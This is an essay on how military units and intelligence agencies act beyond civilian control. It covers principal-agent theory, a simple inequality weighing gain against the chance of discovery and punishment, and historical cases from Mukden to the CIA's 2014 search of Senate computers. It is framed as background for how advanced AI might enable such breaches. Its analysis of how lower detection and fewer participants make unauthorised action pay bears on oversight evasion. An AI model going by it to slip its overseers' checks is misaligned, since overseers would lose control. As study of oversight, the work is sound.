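# Military Units and Agencies Acting Beyond Civilian Control with Advanced AI

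## What is civilian control, and how is it kept without AI?

Civilian control is the rule that lawful civilian authorities decide on policy and the use of force, and that soldiers and intelligence officers carry out those decisions. These professionals know far more about fighting and spying than ministers and legislators do. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes a nested delegation, in which the public delegates to the government and the government delegates to the military. At each step, the party that does the work may do something other than what the party above it wanted. Whether advanced AI could let a command, unit or office act without the consent or knowledge of the civilians in charge depends first on what keeps such bodies obedient now.

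A force strong enough to protect a state can also defy it. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) traces this problem to Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates wants guardians who, like good watchdogs, are fierce to enemies and gentle to friends. A government risks defeat abroad if it weakens an army it fears, and a coup if it strengthens the army without any means of controlling it.

In long-established democracies, a military takeover is unlikely, and the everyday question is who really makes the decisions. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn observe in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), which the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, that the American armed forces have never seriously attempted a coup. Yet almost every secretary of defense since the 1940s has taken office worried that the military had gained too much influence under his predecessor. In such disputes,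 Feaver and Kohn hold that civilians have a right to be wrong, because their authority comes from the electorate's power to choose and dismiss them and doesn't depend on their judging well.

### Why soldiers obey

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that civilian control depends on military professionalism. Under what he called objective control, civilians decide when to use force and what to spend on it, officers decide how to fight, and neither side interferes with the other. Owens describes this as a bargain in which officers get autonomy in military affairs and in return are ready to serve any civilians who lawfully hold power. Huntington expected the bargain to keep the military politically weak while making it strong in war. American officers still learn his model as the normal one.

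Huntington's explanation has weaknesses. *Agency Theory*, a paper on whether Feaver's ideas suit African states, raises the objection that it is circular, because Huntington defines a professional officer partly as one who submits to civilians and then explains the submission by the professionalism. The argument is not circular if officers submit because civilians leave them alone, but then an incentive explains their obedience. The explanation also fits history poorly. Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt interfered extensively with their generals, and civilians habitually intruded into the military's sphere during the Cold War, yet soldiers mostly obeyed.

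Brooks, a political scientist at Marquette University, argued in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) that officers who learn that they have a right to autonomy come to see inspection as an intrusion. Huntington himself concluded that professional standards justify disobedience when a statesman orders something that is militarily absurd and has no political implications. Brooks also cites a 2013 survey in which 23 per cent of retired senior officers thought that an officer should resist carrying out an unwise order even at the risk of a court-martial. The survey measured opinion, not conduct, among people who had already left the service, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a professional ethic secures obedience by itself.

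Feaver, who teaches at Duke University, had offered a rival explanation in *Armed Servants* (2003). He treats civilians as a principal, who delegates a task, and the military as an agent, who carries it out and knows more about it. Economists use the same terms for employers and employees. In his account, the military's obedience depends on whether it expects civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour.

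An agent "works" when it does what the principal wants and "shirks" when it does not, so even a diligent unit is shirking if it pursues a goal that civilians never chose. *Agency Theory* explains that, on Feaver's reading, civilians want more than competent execution of orders. They also want to make the substantive decisions themselves, to decide which decisions to leave to soldiers, and to see nothing done that would later erode their supremacy. An operation that succeeds can still be a breach if it goes against any of these wishes.

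The principal knows less than the agent. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare divide the resulting problems into moral hazard, where the agent behaves badly after taking on the task because nobody can watch it perfectly, and adverse selection, where the wrong agent gets the task because it knows its own character better than the principal does. In an army, adverse selection can arise in choosing commanders. Feaver thinks it at least plausible that commanders with the temperament to win battles are difficult to supervise.

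Civilians can respond with light or intrusive monitoring. With light monitoring, they can limit in advance what they delegate, for example by setting the rules of engagement. They can also select officers carefully, reward good conduct with lighter supervision, or rely on outsiders to raise complaints. More intrusively, they can send auditors, require regular reports, hold hearings or, in the extreme, take a task away altogether. Intrusive monitoring reveals more, but it requires time and expertise from civilians, and they do less of it as those demands grow.

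Feaver's main addition to the economists' version was punishment, which they had tended to take for granted. An employer can dismiss a clerk with little fear of retaliation, but punishing soldiers is dangerous because they are armed, and many coups began with an attempt to do it.

### Forms of acting beyond control

Breaches of civilian control differ in how much authority soldiers or officials take for themselves. They take the least through slow compliance, in which an agency accepts an order but carries it out late, only in part, or after so much preparation that the opportunity to act has passed. Brooks describes this as resistance that the public cannot easily see. Civilian leaders may not recognise it either, because honest caution looks much the same. Feaver and Kohn note that when officers are slow to produce alternatives, civilians see foot-dragging, while the officers blame civilians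 for never giving them a clear objective.

Misleading reports go further, because they change what civilians decide. The military advises on missions it will have to carry out, and *Agency Theory* compares it to a mechanic who diagnoses the car and also sells the repair. Officers who dislike a mission can exaggerate the threat or the cost, or leave out an option that the president might have preferred. Nobody disobeys an order in such a case, because the civilians have given the order that the officers wanted.

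In an unauthorised operation, the agency makes the decision itself instead of influencing the civilians who should make it. The term covers any operation that a state body carries out without approval from the civilians entitled to give it, or with approval they gave after being deceived about the operation. Deception counts because civilians who approve a false description have not approved the actual operation.

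An officer defies civilian control by openly refusing a lawful order that the officer thinks is a mistake. Refusing an unlawful order is different, because it upholds the rule of elected authorities, and soldiers in the United States and many other countries have a duty to do it.

The coup is at the top of the scale. Feaver calls it the ultimate in shirking, because the agent makes itself the principal. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting chief executive. It need not involve bloodshed, and it counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The definition excludes lawful pressure on a leader to resign, plots that were never put into action, and mutinies such as a revolt by Nepalese police over their food rations, which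 did not challenge the prime minister.

More serious breaches on this scale are not always more visible. Defiance and coups happen in the open, so civilians at least know that they have lost control. Slow compliance, misleading reports and unauthorised operations can go on for years without any civilian noticing, so it matters most in these cases who knows what.

A self-coup, in which a leader already in office illegally seizes extra power, is a separate problem. Soldiers may help, but they are following their civilian leader, who is at fault. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list of candidate coups because the leader made the attempt.

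A secret operation that leaders ordered but can deny is not a breach by the agency either, because the people entitled to decide approved it, even if the public knows nothing about it. American law calls this covert action and requires the president to approve it in a written finding. In practice, though, deniability works by keeping the leader's name out of the written record, which is the best evidence of whether an agency obeyed orders or acted on its own. A leader who only hinted at an operation can later deny approving it, and an agency that had no order can say it was acting on a hint.

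Civilian control is harder to judge where a president and a legislature both have authority over the armed forces, because an officer can obey one and deceive the other. Huntington (1956), in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, argued that the American Constitution obstructs civil supremacy under twentieth-century conditions, although its framers cared a great deal about it. Feaver and Kohn describe a milder and more common version of the problem, in which an officer believes in civilian control but thinks the official asking the questions is the wrong civilian. The test has to be a legal one. If the law required a particular civilian's approval, an operation without it is unauthorised, even if another civilian welcomed it.

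### When does it pay to act alone?

Feaver's logic can be written, in a much simplified form, on one line. Suppose that a unit is weighing an operation that its civilian superiors have not approved. It goes ahead when

G > d × q × C

Here G is what the unit gains by acting, d is the chance that civilians discover the operation, q is the chance that they punish the unit if they do, and C is the unit's loss from that punishment. The right-hand side is the expected loss from acting. This simplifies Feaver's model, in which civilians are also players who choose how closely to watch and bear the burden of watching. The numbers below are invented, and the unit of measurement doesn't matter as long as it is the same for gains and losses.

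| Gain (G) | Chance of discovery (d) | Chance of punishment (q) | Cost of punishment (C) | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 | 12 | The unit obeys |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 60 | 7.2 | The unit acts |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 60 | 9 | The unit acts |

The unit's ambition and the penalty are the same in the top two rows, but civilians are less likely to find out in the second. With these values, the unit switches from obeying to disobeying when the chance of discovery falls below about 0.42, so a modest change around that point can reverse its behavior. Harsher penalties are a poor substitute for knowing what the unit does. If the chance of discovery fell to 0.05, the penalty would have to rise from 60 to 500 to hold the same unit back.

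The bottom row shows that good surveillance can also fail if nobody expects punishment to follow. Owens, drawing on Feaver, writes that officers took the threat of punishment seriously for the rest of the Cold War after Harry Truman, an unpopular president, dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, a popular hero. In the 1990s, in his account, civilians monitored the military intrusively, but it still shirked because officers did not expect Bill Clinton to punish them. Yet later in the same article, which defends Donald Rumsfeld's rough handling of the generals, Owens writes that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years. If so, discovery became less likely as well as punishment, and the decade is weaker evidence that q matters separately.

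Punishment varies, though. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) examine when civilians punish insubordination. They start with two cases in which they see little doubt that it occurred: MacArthur's, and General Colin Powell's obstruction of Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

The inequality leaves out a good deal. The unit acts on its own estimates of d and q, which may be wrong, so a reckless commander can act when the true odds are terrible. The inequality also omits honour, which Feaver treated in 2003 as one of the agent's preferences, one that mutes the urge to shirk even when shirking would benefit the agent. He has since given it more weight. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) finds an earlier critique of Huntington right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice, since thirty years of American experience had shown how much norms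 matter. *Principled Agents* (2017) similarly amends the theory to include the culture of the armed services.

The formula breaks down in the extreme case of a coup. Plotters who succeed take over the power to punish, so for them q depends on whether they win. Feaver holds that civilians can punish soldiers only where soldiers are willing to accept punishment, which would limit the theory to settled democracies. *Agency Theory* disputes that limit, arguing that outsiders can punish on a weak government's behalf. It cites the African Union's action against Mauritania after the 2005 coup, but concedes that the action did not reverse the coup. The simple version of the formula is a reasonable guide to breaches short of a coup in a stable state, where the government will remain in power.

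### How civilians find out, and what they do about it

Most familiar methods of oversight raise d, q or both. Budgets help raise both, because an agency that needs money has to explain what it is for, and legislators can cut the money if they dislike what they later learn. An operation with its own source of funds does not have to give that explanation, so unofficial money is a warning sign in itself.

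Inspectors general audit and investigate a department from within or alongside it, which mainly raises the chance of discovering misconduct. Courts matter more after discovery, since military courts can dismiss or imprison an offender. Civilian judges in the United States have tended to defer to the executive on military questions, so they are unlikely to uncover a breach between a general and a minister. Legislative committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, and the US Senate also has power over senior officers because it confirms their promotions. The press and whistleblowers (insiders who disclose wrongdoing) give civilians information through channels the agency does not control.

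McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named the two basic methods of oversight. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators routinely inspect an agency's work for problems, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let others complain, and respond when someone does. Feaver applied both terms to the armed forces. In his account, the military's fire alarms include journalists, defence think tanks, conscripts, and rival services that are glad to report on one another.

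Congress prefers responding to alarms over conducting routine patrols. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) repeats the political scientist Morris Fiorina's explanation that oversight takes time and effort but wins a member few votes. Scandals, by contrast, make headlines. The preference is partly sensible, because alarms direct scarce attention to places where something has gone wrong. Committees also carry out a large volume of routine inquiry that no complaint set off, but these patrols have weaknesses too. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarises the scholar Kamarck's findings that Congress had let its research service shrink, had disregarded its own auditors' list of high-risk agencies and was getting little from inspectors general. Kamarck proposed a new office to carry out patrols permanently.

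It is not safe to assume that oversight of armed forces will fail, or that it will be enough. An alarm is raised only if somebody outside the operation notices it and feels free to speak, and whether such a person exists varies greatly from one kind of operation to another. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a literature split between these two assumptions. Some scholars assume that expert agencies will systematically use their knowledge to mislead legislators, so that delegating power means giving it up. Others see how much oversight there is and assume that it must be enough.

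### Why intelligence services are harder to watch

An army is difficult to hide because it has bases, ships and supply contracts, its casualties have families, and foreign governments and local reporters see it move. An intelligence operation may involve only a small office and leave no public trace. The people it harms are often foreigners who do not know which government harmed them, or citizens who do not know that anyone is reading their messages. Without that knowledge they cannot complain, so "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints, is rarely triggered.

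That makes oversight depend more on patrols, which secrecy also hampers. Legislators who receive a classified briefing cannot discuss it with outside experts, reporters or voters, and few of their staff may hear it. For the most sensitive covert actions, American law lets the president at first notify only eight leaders of Congress. An employee who takes a concern to a newspaper may be committing a crime. The agency usually makes the first decision about what is secret, which gives the agent a large say in what the principal can learn.

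Secrecy can weaken oversight even in the regular military. Brooks recounts how the American command in Afghanistan began in October 2017 to keep secret its figures on the performance and casualties of Afghan government forces. In April 2019 it also stopped its regular assessments of how much of the population the Taliban controlled, district by district. John Sopko, the special inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, complained that almost every measure of success or failure was now either classified or nonexistent, and he thought some of the secrecy needless. Ending the assessments did more harm to oversight than classifying figures, because an inspector with a security clearance can still read figures that are kept from the public and the press. This happened in a large, conventional war in which the United States had spent more than $120 billion on reconstruction alone, and intelligence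 services are more secretive than the regular military to begin with.

Secrecy also lowers the chance of punishment. A public trial or hearing may reveal sources and methods that the government wants to protect, so civilians who discover a breach have a reason to deal with it quietly or let it go. In the inequality, an intelligence office that is considering acting alone may face both a lower d and a lower q than an infantry brigade would, and the two terms are multiplied together.

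### The people an operation needs

All of these bodies depend on people who can expose an operation or refuse to take part in it, which is a check on them even though no statute contains it. An operation of any size needs people to gather information, move money, arrange transport, and fly, shoot, translate or keep records.

The risk that someone will talk rises quickly as more people take part. Suppose that each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing the operation to civilians. With ten participants, the chance of at least one disclosure is a little under 10 per cent. With fifty it is about 40 per cent, and the fifty-fourth takes it past the 0.42 at which the unit in the earlier example would have obeyed. In practice, participants' decisions are not independent. Members of a close unit share loyalties, which makes silence more likely than this calculation suggests,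 while one disclosure can embolden others. Even so, a commander who can manage with fewer people runs less risk of discovery.

Refusal by subordinates removes the option of acting more than it changes the unit's calculation, because a commander cannot carry out an operation if subordinates will not move. According to Powell and Thyne, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed to take power in 1962 because he could not win support throughout the military. They count civilian instigators as coup-makers partly because politicians often begin the attempt and soldiers then decide whether it will succeed.

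People refuse orders for many reasons, including conscience, professional honour, fear of prison and doubt that the plan will work. None of these is quite the same as loyalty to an elected government. The retired officers who thought that an officer should resist an unwise order endorsed the same kind of refusal, even though an unwise order may be lawful. The human check slows anyone who needs other people's cooperation, including civilians who are entitled to it.

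It also depends on what the participants know. Armed forces train their members to act promptly on orders, and secret organisations divide work so that nobody knows more than their task requires. A sergeant who receives an order from a colonel knows the colonel's rank but has no way to check whether a minister authorised the order. A clerk who approves one payment in a chain of twelve may see no reason to refuse or report it.

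## What happened when units and agencies acted on their own in the past?

People needed for unauthorised operations have sometimes refused to help or told others about them, but they have often done as their superiors told them. Official inquiries and historians have documented six cases well enough to compare who had to cooperate, who was deceived, how the operation was exposed, what ended it and who faced consequences. Four cases are from the United States, one is from Japan and one is from France. They range from a five-day revolt to an FBI programme that ran for fifteen years. In several cases, leaders may have wanted the result and preferred not to know how their subordinates got it.

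### Mukden, 1931

Japan's Kwantung Army guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Two of its staff officers, Colonel Itagaki Seishirō and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, wanted Japan to conquer the region, but the cabinet in Tokyo did not. On the night of 18 September 1931, Lieutenant Kawamoto Suemori set off a small charge beside the track near Mukden, now Shenyang. It did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The army blamed Chinese saboteurs, attacked the nearby Chinese barracks and held the city by morning.

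A handful of men staged the explosion. The thousands who carried out the conquest didn't have to join a plot, because their usual commanders gave the orders and the Chinese appeared to have attacked first. Most historians think the plotters also deceived their own commander, General Honjō Shigeru, who approved the wider attack that night. Leaders in Tokyo had heard rumours and sent Major General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to restrain the officers. He sympathised with them and spent the evening of the explosion as their guest at a Mukden restaurant without delivering his message.

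Japan's consul-general in Mukden suspected the truth almost at once and cabled the foreign minister that the army seemed to have planned the affair. On 19 September the cabinet resolved to keep the fighting from spreading. Two days later the commander of Japan's army in Korea sent troops over the border without the emperor's approval, which he needed. The cabinet could have refused to pay for the troops, but it agreed to on 22 September, and the emperor then approved the move retroactively.

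The officers had good reason to expect this. In 1928 another colonel in the Kwantung Army, Kōmoto Daisaku, had killed the Manchurian warlord Zhang Zuolin by blowing up his train. The prime minister promised the emperor that he would punish those responsible, but the army resisted. Kōmoto lost his post without facing a court-martial, and the prime minister resigned. In Feaver's model, the officers in 1931 had a high chance of being discovered but almost no chance of being punished.

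Nobody stopped the conquest, and in March 1932 the army set up a puppet state, Manchukuo. A League of Nations commission under Lord Lytton rejected Japan's claim of self-defence later that year, and Japan then left the League. Itagaki became war minister in 1938. The Allies hanged him in 1948 for his part in Japan's wars and for atrocities against prisoners, not for disobeying Tokyo. They never tried Ishiwara. Japan's constitution complicates the case because it gave command of the armed forces to the emperor and left the cabinet with no clear authority over operations, but the plotters did not have the emperor's approval either.

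### Algiers, 1961

In January 1961 three-quarters of French voters approved self-determination for Algeria, where France had been fighting an independence movement since 1954. On the night of 21 April a group of retired generals led by Maurice Challe, a former commander of all French forces there, seized Algiers with a Foreign Legion parachute regiment. They wanted to force President Charles de Gaulle to keep Algeria French. Unlike the plotters at Mukden, they acted openly, so they had to rely more on persuasion than on deception.

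One regiment of professionals was enough to take Algiers, but holding Algeria required the cooperation of regional commanders and several hundred thousand troops, most of them conscripts, as well as aircraft and supplies from France. On 23 April de Gaulle went on radio and television and forbade every soldier to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts heard him on transistor radios, and in many units they refused to move, disabled vehicles or locked up officers who had sided with the revolt. Some air force crews flew their transport aircraft to France, out of the plotters' reach. Challe surrendered on 26 April.

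French accounts often call this the victory of the transistors, which gives the conscripts a little too much credit. General Henri de Pouilly, who commanded the army corps at Oran, refused to join, and many other senior officers waited to see who would win. Challe also wanted to avoid fighting other Frenchmen. Still, the 23 April broadcast let every soldier with a radio know that the government had not approved the generals' orders and that refusing them was lawful, which nothing in an ordinary chain of command does.

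Courts sentenced Challe and another general, André Zeller, to fifteen years each. They sentenced two others, Raoul Salan and Edmond Jouhaud, to death in their absence, but France executed neither. General Jean-Louis Nicot, a senior air force officer in Paris, went to prison partly for complying slowly, because he had held up orders for the government's counter-attack. De Gaulle's government amnestied the surviving prisoners by 1968, and a 1982 law restored generals to their rank. Soldiers' reluctance mattered again in South Korea in 2024, although there the orders came from the elected president.

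### The FBI's COINTELPRO, 1956–71

COINTELPRO, short for counter-intelligence program, was the FBI's secret effort to disrupt political groups inside the United States. It began in 1956 with the Communist Party and spread to the Ku Klux Klan, black civil rights and nationalist organisations, and students who opposed the Vietnam War. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, falsely labelled people as informers and tried to get people fired. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. a tape made with hidden microphones and a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

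The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, counted 2,370 disruptive actions that FBI headquarters had approved. Field offices proposed the actions, headquarters decided which to approve, and the FBI needed no help from outsiders. Hundreds of employees therefore took part, and almost none refused. William Sullivan, who ran the domestic intelligence division for much of the period, told the committee that he had never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether the work was lawful.

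The programme's victims did not know about it, and it stayed secret until eight activists burgled the FBI's small office in Media, Pennsylvania, on 8 March 1971. They took more than a thousand documents and posted selected copies to newspapers. Most editors held back at first, but the *Washington Post* confirmed that the files were genuine and put the story on its front page. One routing slip bore the unexplained word COINTELPRO. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed the programme within weeks because he feared further exposure. Carl Stern, a television reporter, had to sue to get documents explaining the word, and received them in December 1973.

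The FBI's routine record-keeping made all of this possible, and its officials knew the records were dangerous. For the FBI's own burglaries, they used a "do not file" procedure that kept the paperwork out of the central index so they could destroy it later.

It is less clear how much the FBI's superiors knew. In 1958 Hoover told Eisenhower's cabinet about the campaign against the Communist Party, and he later sent attorneys general letters that described parts of the work in general terms. The Church Committee judged that these reports had not conveyed what the FBI was really doing. It also blamed presidents and attorneys general who had demanded political intelligence without asking how the FBI obtained it. Nobody went to prison for COINTELPRO. In 1980 a jury convicted two senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, for approving illegal searches in a related investigation, but Ronald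 Reagan pardoned both the next year.

### General Lavelle's air strikes, 1971–72

General John Lavelle took command of the American air war in Vietnam in July 1971. The United States had stopped its regular bombing of North Vietnam in 1968 but still sent reconnaissance aircraft there with fighter escorts. The escorts could attack in a "protective reaction strike" if a missile or gun site fired on American aircraft or was "activated against" them, which normally meant that its radar had locked on. *Violating Reality*, a National War College case study (Clodfelter, 2016), explains that by December 1971 the North Vietnamese had linked their long-range radars to their missile sites. A site then needed its own radar for only a few seconds, which left pilots almost no time to escape. Lavelle reasoned that the linked system was active against any aircraft over the North, so his escorts could always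 shoot first.

On 23 January 1972 Lavelle's aircraft bombed the airfield at Dong Hoi, and a crew radioed that there had been no enemy reaction. Lavelle told his staff that they could not report that. He later said he had meant that they should report hostile radar, but his operations chief took him to mean that crews must report enemy fire. The standard computer form had no entry for radar anyway, so intelligence clerks entered anti-aircraft fire, and they did the same after later strikes. Meanwhile, the wing sent truthful summaries to Lavelle's headquarters through a separate channel. Clodfelter sees these summaries as strong evidence that Lavelle intended no deception, since a man planning to mislead his superiors would hardly have created an accurate record. That is a fair point about intent, but nearly 200 recipients still got the false form.

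The Senate Armed Services Committee later reviewed the promotions of 180 Air Force and Navy officers who had been involved in the disputed strikes. The person who objected was a sergeant, Lonnie Franks, who questioned returning crews. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (2007), a crew told him on 25 January that nobody had fired at them but they had to report that someone had. Two superiors told Franks he was under orders to record enemy fire. He wrote to Senator Harold Hughes, a critic of the war, whose office received the letter on 8 March. The Air Force's inspector general was flying to Saigon the next day.

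The inspector general found 28 unauthorised missions, totalling 147 flights, in a period when Lavelle's command flew at least 25,000. The Air Force removed Lavelle and told the public that he had retired for "personal and health reasons". When the real reason came out, the Senate committee voted 14 to 2 to retire him as a major general, two ranks below his previous rank. For three decades the case looked like a plain breach of civilian control, and military academies taught it as one.

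Then the National Archives released Richard Nixon's secret White House recordings. On 3 February 1972, Ellsworth Bunker, the American ambassador in Saigon, asked Nixon for more freedom to bomb missile sites. The transcript from the State Department's Office of the Historian, *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, shows Nixon widening "protective reaction" to include preventive attacks on missile sites, while wanting General Creighton Abrams, Lavelle's superior, to keep using the old name in public. "Do it, but don't say it," he told Bunker, and he asked who was going to say that the enemy had not fired. Nixon was asking for the same misdescription that Lavelle's command had used in its first false report eleven days earlier.

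Lavelle's defenders have other evidence. Lavelle always said that Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, had told him in Saigon to read the rules liberally and not to ask Washington for an interpretation. Laird confirmed this in a 2007 letter quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Justice Rejected* (2011). In June 1972 Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he didn't want Lavelle "made a goat". Two weeks later Nixon told a press conference that the bombing "wasn't authorized" and that relieving Lavelle had been proper.

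The recordings don't establish that Lavelle was authorised to carry out all the disputed strikes. Six came before the 3 February conversation, so it can't have authorised them. In that conversation Nixon also barred attacks on the North from 17 February to 1 March, while he visited China, but Lavelle's aircraft carried out seven of the disputed strikes during that period. A written directive of 4 February allowed attacks on missile sites only after the expected enemy offensive had begun, no earlier than March, and with the president's final clearance. The Caseys, the father and son who wrote the 2007 magazine article, found no direct evidence that Bunker passed on the oral instruction.

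A meeting on 2 February is similarly ambiguous. Moss and Nichter (2010), in *It's a bad rap for him*, present it as the moment Nixon clearly ordered a looser rule, while Laird protested that nobody disagreed. But in the exchange they print, Nixon mostly describes what commanders may do once the enemy offensive starts, which fits the written directive better than it fits Lavelle's strikes.

Clodfelter answers some of these objections. Nixon liked to issue a cautious policy in writing and give the real one orally. Laird sent him detailed daily reports of the strikes during the China trip, and Nixon did not order them to stop. Lavelle had also consulted Abrams or Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about several of the early strikes. But both were military officers who could not give civilian approval, and Abrams told the Senate in 1972 that Lavelle had acted against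 the rules. Laird's word matters more because he was the civilian in the chain of command.

Officials have never settled whether Lavelle exceeded his orders. An Air Force board cleared him in 2009, and Barack Obama nominated him for his old rank in 2010. The Los Angeles Times article *Fight to vindicate general dies in the Senate* (2010) reported that Kissinger told reporters that year that Nixon had issued no formal orders and that Lavelle had repeatedly violated existing ones. Stevenson, who had worked for a member of the Senate committee in 1972, warned in *Don't Rehabilitate General Lavelle* that restoring the rank could damage civil-military relations. Senators Carl Levin and John McCain declined to hold a vote, citing the seven strikes and the false reports.

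The Air Force then asked William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, for an independent review. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Lavelle* (2023), Webster concluded in 2015 that Nixon and Lavelle's superiors had approved the strikes implicitly and orally, outside the published rules, but that Lavelle bore some responsibility for the false reports. A later Department of Defense paper (2025) quotes a section of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 on Lavelle's posthumous advancement, with the public law number still blank.

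Webster seems to divide the blame about right, except for the strikes during the China trip, for which the only recorded presidential instruction was to stop. Whatever Nixon wanted, the false forms also kept Congress from learning that the rules had changed in practice.

### Iran-Contra, 1984–86

From October 1984 to October 1986, Congress prohibited military aid to the Contras, rebels who were fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. White House staff on the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, arranged aid anyway. *Executive Summary, Final Report of the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra Matters* (Walsh, 1993) describes a second secret operation that sold American weapons to Iran against the government's stated policy, with some of the proceeds going to the Contras. Lawrence Walsh was the prosecutor a panel of judges appointed to investigate.

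National security adviser Robert McFarlane, his successor John Poindexter, a vice admiral, and Marine Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North ran most of the Iran-Contra operation from the National Security Council. They had too few people to fly cargo or manage bank accounts, so North turned to Richard Secord, a retired general, and his business partner, Albert Hakim. Their private network had aircraft, a ship, an airstrip and Swiss accounts. Congressional investigators traced nearly $48 million from arms sales and donations through the network, and Saudi Arabia gave the Contras about $32 million more, none of which needed a vote in Congress.

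Newspaper reports in 1985 alerted Congress that North was helping the Contras, and members of the House asked the NSC about it. McFarlane sent written denials, and in August 1986 North gave the House intelligence committee false assurances in person. The members accepted them and dropped the inquiry. Press warnings are of little use if overseers respond by asking the people under suspicion and believing their answers.

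Two events that autumn were harder to explain away. In October, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the network's supply aircraft and captured a surviving crew member. In November, a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran. North and his secretary, Fawn Hall, shredded and altered documents, and Poindexter tore up a written finding in which Reagan had retroactively approved an arms shipment. Justice Department lawyers still found a memo in North's office that described the diversion of money to the Contras. Poindexter and North had also deleted thousands of computer messages, but investigators recovered many of the messages from White House backup tapes that the two men had not known about.

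Reagan approved the arms sales and signed an order in January 1986 to keep them from Congress, so his staff did not defy him on either. He had also told McFarlane to keep the Contras together "body and soul" during the ban. Poindexter, however, testified that he alone had approved the diversion and had deliberately not told Reagan, so that the president could deny it. North said he had assumed Reagan approved and had written memos asking for that approval. Walsh found no credible evidence that Reagan knew of the diversion, but concluded that he had created the conditions for his subordinates' crimes.

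The Office of the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* found that high-ranking officials had violated laws and executive orders. Reagan, George H. W. Bush and others responded with a 1,149-page rebuttal. They called the findings "fantasy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Officials Denounce Report as ‘Fantasy’* (1994), and Bush accused Walsh of treating ordinary friction between Congress and the White House as a crime. Bush's argument has some merit for the arms sales, because lawyers disagreed about how long a president could delay telling Congress. It is much weaker for the diversion, which neither the president nor Congress had approved, by Poindexter's own account.

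Walsh charged fourteen people. According to the Office of the Independent Counsel, juries convicted four and seven pleaded guilty. One case collapsed because the administration refused to declassify information the defendant needed, and presidential pardons ended the other two before trial. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the investigation took seven years and cost $40 million. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and Poindexter because the trials might have been influenced by testimony they had given Congress under a promise of immunity. Poindexter had been sentenced to six months on each count, according to the Office's *Summary of Prosecutions*. Bush then pardoned six others on Christmas Eve 1992, which the National Security Archive describes as Walsh's final defeat.

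After the reversals and pardons, the only convictions left standing were those of Secord, Hakim and three other private participants, and none were of government officials. Congress had given witnesses immunity during its inquiry, which made it more likely that the facts would come out but harder to punish those responsible.

### The CIA and the Senate's computers, 2014

In 2009 the Senate's intelligence committee began to investigate how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that committee staff read its files in a building it leased in Virginia, on a network it ran. Part of the network was reserved for the committee. In 2010 the staff noticed that more than 900 documents or pages the CIA had given them had disappeared from that part.

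The committee's staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review that supported many of their criticisms. The agency said it had never meant to hand over the drafts. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's part of the network to learn how the staff had got them. The agency's inspector general later identified five employees (two lawyers and three information technology staff) who had improperly gained or arranged access. This case needed fewer people than any of the others. The five already had the technical means to get in, and the committee's staff had no system of their own for storing their work.

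John Brennan, the CIA's director, told the committee's leaders about the search himself that month. Newspapers reported it in March, and Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, then said in a Senate speech that the agency might have violated the constitutional separation of powers. Brennan publicly denied that the CIA had hacked into the committee's computers. In July the inspector general confirmed the improper access and found that the three technical employees had not been candid with his investigators. He also found that the agency had relied on inaccurate information when it asked the Justice Department to consider charges against Senate staff. Brennan apologised.

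The CIA argued that it owned the network and had a duty to trace a possible leak of classified papers. Brennan had ordered his staff to find out what had happened, and one of the lawyers understood him to mean by whatever means necessary. A review board that Brennan appointed attributed this to a misunderstanding, blamed the vague agreement with the Senate and recommended no discipline. The Justice Department brought no charges. Brennan had told his staff to stop once the dispute began, but the CIA's security office did not know about the order and went on to search the Senate staff's emails. Brennan had no need to hint at anything, because he had asked for an answer without asking how his employees would get it. He then could not stop them promptly.

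### Rogue or deniable?

Senator Frank Church said in July 1975 that the CIA might have behaved like a "rogue elephant" when it plotted to kill foreign leaders, but his own committee did not adopt the idea. In its report on the assassination plots that November, the committee wrote that the system of command was so ambiguous that it could not be certain who had known of the plots or authorised them. In its final report in 1976, it concluded that the CIA, broadly speaking, was not out of control. The House inquiry under Otis Pike went further and called the agency "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser.

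The committee heard good evidence that the ambiguity was deliberate. Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, testified that nobody wanted to embarrass a president by discussing assassination in front of him. Officials spoke to presidents in euphemisms, and a president who wanted Fidel Castro gone did not have to specify the method.

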